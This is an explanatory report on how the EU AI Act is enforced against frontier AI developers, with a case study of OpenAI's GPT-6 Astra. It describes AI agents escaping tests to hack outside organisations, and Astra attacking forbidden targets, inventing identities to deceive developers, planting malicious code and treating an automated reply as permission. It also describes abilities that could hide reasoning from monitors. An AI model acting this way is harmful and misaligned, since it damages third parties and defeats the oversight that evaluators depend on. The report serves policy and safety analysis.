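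Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that restriction is a limited remedy because a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He wants regulators to specify what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. AISI adopted a version of this after its own incident in July by tightening its controls on internet access.

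### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider that has, intentionally or through negligence:

- broken its duties under the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- ignored a measure requested under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

All four have the same ceiling:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

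Turnover means the previous financial year's revenue, so making a loss does not lower a developer's maximum fine. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, 3% is €1.2 billion. For one with €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies instead, which is 15% of its turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover.

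These are maximums. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. So a small European developer that files a document late is unlikely to be fined 15% of its revenue.

Some press coverage quoted higher figures. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for example, gave a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover. That is the Act's ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, which now include making non-consensual intimate images. It does not apply to GPAI providers' duties.

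Even so, a 3% fine could be very large for an EU technology case. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to etailment, a German trade publication. Corrective orders may be a greater threat than fines, however. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected them to outnumber major fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. A company that cannot offer its model until it has proved compliance could lose more than it would from a single fine.

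### The developer's right to be heard

Article 94 gives GPAI providers the procedural rights that companies already have under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must give its exact reasons for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. Before it takes a measure, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, such as a dangerous model, it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

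As a further safeguard, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding on a fine. Article 101 also requires the Commission to adopt more detailed procedural rules.

A company can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. For most Commission decisions, the judges check whether the decision was lawful and either uphold or annul it. On fines they have unlimited jurisdiction, which means they can raise the amount as well as lower it. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company that wants to keep selling a restricted model during the case has to persuade the court to grant an interim order.

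These protections slow enforcement. An American company with a large legal budget could contest a fine for years, during which it might release several new generations of models.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The other reported date, 29 August, is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on 26 August as saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

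One set of requests, on safety and security, covered how companies protect their models, let independent outsiders evaluate them and monitor them after launch. Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that these requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

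The other set dealt with copyright and transparency. Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. Targeting companies that had not joined the dialogues fits the Commission's stated preference for talking first.

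Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), citing the Commission, instead puts the total for both subjects at more than 30. Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for GPAI providers, describes additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, so some companies may have received both kinds. Either way, the requests went to many more companies than the handful whose models AISI tests.

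The Commission has not named the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October. No leading Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice, so the requests may have been the first formal demand for some of these companies to show how they comply.

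### Whether a "simple" request is binding

The AI Office titled the August requests "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion. Under EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, and it risks a fine only if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. The Commission must issue a formal decision to compel an answer.

The amended AI Act contains the same distinction, but according to Mondaq it is in the rules for finished AI systems. Article 91 governs requests to providers of GPAI models and has only one kind of request. The company "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Virkkunen said in June that such requests would become "mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

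Model providers therefore have to answer a request, whatever its title. A company that stayed silent could still argue that the word "simple" had misled it about its duty, and a court might reduce the fine on that ground. That defence would be risky, particularly for a developer that also wants the AI Office to accept its safety assessments.

### Products built on the company's own model

Article 75, as amended by the 2026 Omnibus, gives the AI Office authority over some finished products. For example, the office supervises ChatGPT as well as the models behind it, because OpenAI makes both. If an unrelated company builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot.

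This arrangement avoids having one regulator examine the model while as many as 27 others examine the product. It also gives the AI Office powers over systems, such as chatbots, that it lacks over models. Under the new Article 75a, officials can inspect a system provider's premises and interview people during an inspection, according to Mondaq. For an inquiry into a model alone, they would have to rely on requests and evaluations.

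Article 75 also covers AI systems inside very large online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

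Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has contained its own ban on AI systems that make such images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a system breaks the ban only if the company intends that use or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that adequate safeguards do not prevent. The ability to produce them is not enough by itself. In a new case like Grok's, the AI Office would therefore have to examine both what users had managed to produce and how well the safeguards worked.

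### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on 14 October 2026 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case involved the July attack on Hugging Face, while the Anthropic case involved models that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported in July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public.

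Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) expands on the Euronews story. It reports that the two companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies.

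These are the same three subjects as in the August requests, so Euronews was probably describing those requests rather than a new round. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the AI Office wrote to the companies on the advice of the Scientific Panel, which Virkkunen had convened on 9 October, but that is unlikely if the requests had already gone out in August.

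It can be misleading to say the AI Office is "investigating" a company because it has sent a request for information. Such a request comes before any formal investigation, as Boursorama noted when the Commission confirmed the requests in September. The office can put the same questions to a company it does not suspect of anything.

A third incident may cause OpenAI more trouble. In May 2026 its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required. The AI Office can establish that a report is missing much more easily than it can judge the other two incidents, where it is hard to prove whether or not a company's precautions were good enough.

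### The case that the Act does not cover internal tests

The agents caused these incidents during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

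The Act's text strongly supports his reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, in the Act's introductory text, repeats this for product-oriented testing (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If an unreleased model is not a GPAI model under the Act, the duties of GPAI providers cannot apply to it.

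The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers for the public, also states that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release.

An escape does not obviously count as placing a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service.

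The Act would then leave the matter to other laws. Article 2(8) requires companies to follow other applicable EU law when they test. Hacking is a crime throughout the EU, and victims can sue for damages. But prosecutions and lawsuits address harm after it happens, while the AI Office's task is to make companies reduce the risk beforehand.

### The case that it does

The Commission told Soares that the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because its duty to reduce systemic risks expressly covers "the development" of a model. Article 52 also supports it, because a company may have to notify the Commission of a model long before launch. These provisions would achieve little if the Act did not cover anything before launch.

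According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official took a more limited position, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the Hugging Face attack would qualify because the platform operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

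The official's test is hard to find in the Act. The rules for GPAI models apply when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act does not treat as the same thing as having an effect on the market. The closest provision is Article 2(8), which does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such tests as temporary trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, much better than it fits an agent that breaks out.

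The official's position also seems inconsistent with the RubyGems case. If the Act required OpenAI to report an incident that began in a test in May, at least one of the Act's duties already applied to testing.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts a model just because it stays in-house. The Commission takes the view that essential internal use can place a model on the market. This could matter in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. If OpenAI also relied on that model to run or build its products, it would struggle to describe the model as purely experimental. The internal-use argument fails if OpenAI used the model only for research.

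### Which reading is more convincing

Whether the AI Office can investigate a company's tests probably depends on whether the model reaches the EU market. A company that tests a model and later sells it in the EU becomes a provider, and Article 55 then requires it to have dealt with the risks from that model's development. The AI Office can reasonably ask what went wrong in the tests and what the company did about it. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before release, so it does not protect a company that is testing a model already on the EU market.

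The Commission's case is weakest for a research model that the company never sells or uses for its services. The exemption's wording fits such a model almost exactly, and a court would have to rely on the Act's general purpose to avoid applying it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around market release, and that there is no clear consensus on how its powers apply before release.

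The dispute matters more for orders and fines than for requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market that carry the additional duties for systemic risk. The AI Office can ask how the companies secure those models, and the answer will often cover the same test environments and staff used for unreleased models. Fining a company over an unreleased model, or ordering it to change the model, would need a much firmer legal basis. An order to withdraw a model would make no sense if the model had never been on the market.

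Fault would also be contested. The Commission must show that a company acted intentionally or negligently, and no developer is likely to have wanted its agent to attack Hugging Face. Gori compares this with the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The company's precautions would be the central evidence for a fine based on negligence. The Commission would find it harder to punish an escape that defeated state-of-the-art controls than one that involved a misconfigured test or an ignored alarm.

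### Incidents that came before the powers

Timing is a further obstacle to fines. The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers began on 2 August, after the RubyGems incident in May, the Hugging Face attack in mid-July and Anthropic's disclosure of its three breaches on 30 July.

The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, so they cannot claim that the law allowed them to neglect security in the meantime. But EU law generally forbids a penalty harsher than the one that applied at the time of the conduct, and a company could argue that no fine applied in July. The Commission could reply that the Act had been in force since 2024 and companies knew when the fines would begin.

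A breach that continued after 2 August would be easier to punish. If OpenAI still had not filed the RubyGems report by then, or if either company still had inadequate security, the Commission could base a fine on the period after that date. It could also fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to the August requests without settling the timing or the dispute about testing.

### The state of enforcement in December 2026

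Bot Mutiny noted on 19 October that Euronews had reported neither a finding that either company had broken the Act nor a response from them. No order or fine against a GPAI provider had become public either. On 2 December Mätzler was still analysing the August requests for lessons about what the AI Office expects, which suggests that the office had not imposed a major penalty since then. It could have sent further requests or begun negotiating commitments without announcing it.

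Three or four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of reluctance to impose them. The Commission has at least increased public pressure on providers. According to etailment, a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could have models restricted or recalled.

Critics want the AI Office to go further. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said the requests were a necessary first step but would not be enough by themselves. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs. He said the Commission must now give it the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

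## Whether the AI Office can test models itself

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a frontier developer to reduce a model's risks, so its power over such models depends on what the AI Office can test. The office has the formal power to demand more access than AISI is known to get by agreement. But no evaluation by the office had become public by early December 2026, and a different body ran the confirmed EU tests of the newest American models.

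### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check whether the provider of any GPAI model is meeting its duties, but only if a formal request for information has not produced enough to decide. It can also investigate systemic risks to the EU without making such a request first, but only for models with systemic risk. The Act mentions an alert from the Scientific Panel as a particular reason to open this kind of investigation, but does not require one.

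In both cases the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need their consent. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. When it then requests access, it must give the legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.

A developer that refuses access risks as large a fine as one that breaks its duties, but the Commission has no way to seize the model. If the US government barred foreigners from accessing a model, as it did in June 2026, the developer might have to choose between paying an EU fine and breaking the US order.

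### What the office can ask to see

The Act mentions source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

Under this regulation, officials can request a model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. They can request everything available to the developer's employees, which is the kind of white-box access RUSI recommends.

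The developer must also make sure that no technical limit seriously hinders the test. This rule probably covers filters like the cyber classifiers that AISI switched off for its own tests, although the regulation does not mention safeguards. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the model's responses as well, which matters because one attempt at a cyber range can use 100 million tokens.

If necessary, the Commission can make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But logs also help people notice when an agent misbehaves. AISI stopped its runs in July 2026 because its security team saw unusual data transfers, so the AI Office would need its own monitoring in place before it had the developer's logging turned off.

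The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so companies can dispute some requests. For example, a developer could object to handing over model weights for a persuasion test because evaluators can run that test through an API.

The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can do this on a preliminary finding that a company has broken the Act, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The regulation does not require the AI Office to evaluate the model first. A company might challenge such an order in court by arguing that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedural rules, not to give itself a new power to block models.

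### Experts from outside the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can pick them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a procurement procedure or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

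These rules are sensible but may be hard to apply, because qualified evaluators are scarce and many rely on the developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude an expert with past contracts, so the Commission can still appoint one, but the developer can then cite those contracts to dispute results it dislikes.

### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and Alessandro Abate, the office's lead scientific adviser. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, chairs the panel. Most members work in academia, the Commission says, so the panel can advise on tests but can't replace full-time evaluators.

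The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of members must approve the alert, which must state the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. An alert can lead to a request for information, an evaluation, corrective measures or a designation of systemic risk. If the panel only wants information from a developer, a third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise the request.

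The Commission can use most of these powers without an alert, but it would find alerts awkward to ignore because it chose the experts who issue them.

No qualified alert had become public by early December, but the Commission could have received one without announcing it, because an alert might contain trade secrets. The panel has discussed the subject that would justify an alert. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The agenda also covered how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

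### Staff and hired help

The AI Office had around 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* That is fewer than the Commission planned in 2024, and most work outside the small unit that evaluates models. Recruitment is difficult because the Commission pays staff on the EU civil service's fixed scales, which leave little room to match what AI companies offer engineers.

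The office has therefore turned to contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of work in six lots. According to the notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the office needed help monitoring providers and assessing the risks of their models. The EU AI Act Newsletter lists the lots' subjects, and a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the values of the first four.

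| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Risks to society; software for testing agents | €2.28 million together |

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the first lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Over three years, they will work out with the AI Office how an attacker might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and what level of model ability should cause concern. They will also build tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new models. SecureBio had already won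 a contract for biological tests from AISI's American counterpart (SecureBio, 2026).

Less is public about the other contracts. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it is involved in the lot on risks to society.

The contractors' new tests will be private to the Commission, according to another copy of the European Commission notice. Developers often know published tests in advance and may train on them, so private tests could give the office information that is missing from a company's own report. But the budget is small. If all six contracts run for three years, they will cost about €3 million a year. AISI's annual budget is more than twenty times as large, although it also pays for staff and for research unrelated to testing.

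### Somewhere to run the tests

In September 2026 the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, etailment reported. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, but would not say which model versions were involved or give other details. The environments were evidently unfinished a month after enforcement began.

An environment like this has to keep agents away from outside systems, which AISI failed to do in July. If it holds a model's weights, it also has to protect them from theft. Politico raised the security question in May, and a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised only that officials would take the necessary precautions. Evaluators could avoid storing the weights by working on the developer's own machines, but they would then rely on the company they were examining to keep the test confidential.

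### Which models the EU has seen

The AI Office had no access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, although AISI had tested it by then. By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without gaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for it. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported that the two sides had not yet discussed access.

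OpenAI was more forthcoming and offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber that May. Officials had not decided whether the model would go to the AI Office, the Commission department that houses it, or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Decoder concluded that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. This was true at the time because the power to demand it only began in August. The later record suggests the Commission still preferred to negotiate.

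Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, but talks over the type and scope of access lasted months, and the American export controls complicated them further. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* adds that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

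ENISA's findings could help the AI Office understand what these models can do in a cyber attack, but they don't replace an Article 92 evaluation. ENISA obtained the models by agreement, and its expertise doesn't cover biological weapons or manipulation. An EU official also admitted in October that the EU could again have trouble getting access to a new American model.

The AI Office can download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI's tests of such models cost so little that money is hardly an obstacle. The office may already be running similar tests informally.

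The AI Office has not carried out a formal evaluation, partly because in October it was still reviewing the replies to its first requests for information. But it could have opened an investigation of systemic risk without waiting for those replies, and the summer's incidents would have been a good reason to do so.

### Whether the powers exceed the expertise

Harshvardhan Pandit, the Trinity College Dublin researcher, told AFP that the office needed "far more people and technical expertise". Finland and Estonia wrote in November that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that models were becoming harder to evaluate and that doing so required talent, expertise and enough time (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce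 zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

A shortage of expertise would matter most in a dispute. Suppose the AI Office found that a model could take over a simulated company network. The developer could reply that the office had made too few attempts, that a real network would be harder to attack and that its own, larger team had got different results. Officials would have to answer each point well enough to convince a court.

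The Commission's best reply is that a regulator does not have to run every test itself. Medicines regulators, for instance, mostly judge trials that manufacturers have paid for. The AI Act likewise makes developers evaluate their own models, and the Code of Practice makes signatories bring in outside evaluators. The AI Office can concentrate on judging whether the evidence is good enough, and the Commission can fine a company that gives incomplete answers.

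The office has started to set standards for that evidence. Virkkunen said the office sent its security requests to about ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with guidance on how an external evaluation should work. The office also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. It put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

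In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should be allowed to do this, what they should see and when a company may delay or censor their findings. Because these questions are still open, embedded evaluation will not soon make up for the office's lack of staff.

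Relying on outside evidence also leaves important choices to the developer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies decide what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that nothing requires companies to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her argument somewhat understates the Code, which requires signatories to explain to the AI Office why they consider a risk acceptable. But each company uses its own terms, and the public sees little of these explanations. A common format would help a small team compare the reports.

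The Commission's reply is convincing for routine supervision, because an expert can spot a missing biology test or a token budget that is far too small without repeating the whole evaluation. The reply is weaker when a company and its chosen evaluator both insist that a model is safe. The office then needs its own people who can check that claim, and it needs them in place beforehand, because building a cyber range or a set of biology tests takes much longer than a product launch.

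Hungary wants EU experts involved before that point. In October it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team that would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a model's development. Its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, pressed the idea again on 1 December, saying that voluntary commitments by developers were not enough (444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026)). The team would need the same scarce specialists as the AI Office, and would probably need new legislation because the Act largely exempts models that have not reached the market.

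## How one model passes through both systems

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began and while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold. AISI had tested the model beforehand, and OpenAI published the main results on launch day. OpenAI also had duties under the AI Act, but very little is public about how it met them.

### What OpenAI concluded about its own model

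Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model gets that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer, and that it had gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

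Outside evidence at launch was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Before launching the model, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of it, monitored all its tool use and made it pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It paused internal work that did not meet the new rules, and began the release with a limited set of organisations. The company attributes the new security measures to the July attack on Hugging Face and its own finding that Astra might be Critical. It does not attribute them to AISI or EU law.

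### What AISI tested, and with what access

AISI's director has confirmed the pre-release tests, as Mint reported, but OpenAI gives no dates for them. AISI based one test on recent attacks by AI models on real software projects, and its own incident of 25–28 July is the closest known match. If the test was based on that incident, AISI did the work in the last five weeks or so before launch. AISI said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

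AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning, which RUSI would call grey-box access. This was more than it had for its July study of cheating, when it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The published tests did not involve Astra's weights or internal workings.

The new test was about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people build on. AISI gave Astra a hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. There was no internet access, and other AI models simulated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach a real system or person. This design probably also let AISI study the July behaviour while its riskiest tests were paused, although AISI has not given that as the reason.

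Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions to a project so that the maintainers would trust its malicious code. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions had been less reliable in July, when agents targeted real people even though AISI's instructions, according to OpenAI, named several systems as out of scope.

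AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra. It found that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, had a 50% success rate on maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing from anyone who reads its reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and warned that the model might have seen some of the maths problems in training.

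One result was reassuring. In a simulated AI company, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

### What changed after AISI reported its results

The public knows what AISI told OpenAI only from the summary in the system card. The two parts of the card that report AISI's work do not mention any resulting change to the model or its safeguards, though OpenAI may have made changes without describing them.

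One of AISI's findings would have been fairly easy to act on. OpenAI's interface is supposed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber attacks. AISI warned that if this continued after release, it could undermine monitoring, including the monitoring AISI planned for its own tests. No fix appears in the six entries in the card's change log up to 29 September.

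AISI's work changed what outsiders could learn about Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it published at launch, claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's tests supported this. OpenAI hid an easy but forbidden target near a very hard hacking task, and GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

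AISI's simulation gave a less reassuring result on the same trait, which a customer who read only the overview would have missed. The two results are consistent, because a model can leave one kind of forbidden target alone and attack another. OpenAI cautioned that its test covered only two planted services. But a developer that chooses all the tests can easily overlook the kind its model fails, and in this case AISI, an outside body, supplied such a test.

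### The 29.2% result

On 28 September AISI published a fuller comparison. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

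The headline figure is much higher than the 12% in the system card. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the margin of error on 60 of 499 runs is only about three percentage points either way. AISI said in the card that follow-up experiments were under way, which suggests that it probably changed the simulation, the instructions or the way it counted attacks. The increase does not indicate that Astra became more dangerous after its release.

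The comparison between models is more informative than either absolute rate. Astra attacked more than four times as often as its predecessor, which OpenAI had described as less well aligned. Astra was also the only one of the three models to ask permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. A model that asks first is easier to control if a person answers, but many agents run without anyone watching, and an automated reply like this one could then lead to harm.

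AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the environment. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the open internet. But Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones in July, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation gives real people little protection.

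Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had the same difficulty. It had three days to test Astra before launch and found that the model's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights does not solve this problem, so the AI Office's greater legal rights would not necessarily have produced a clearer answer.

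### The hardened network

AISI published its strongest evidence about Astra's hacking ability on 1 December, three months after the launch. Its newest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and planted no route for an attacker to find. The models started without login details and had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research systems' administrator.

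*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 72% to 100%, so this small number of runs is enough to show a reliable ability. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

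These results support OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical, but they do not prove that the model could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

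GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published these results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required an extra security review for wider access. OpenAI did not say that AISI's findings had led to either measure.

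The findings had a clearer effect on the British government. AISI gave them to the prime minister before his speech on AI that week, and the National Cyber Security Centre used them to tell organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

### What EU law required, date by date

Astra almost certainly exceeded the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, judging by its place among the most capable models. The dates below also assume that OpenAI first offered it in the EU on 3 September, but OpenAI released it in stages, so EU customers may have received it later.

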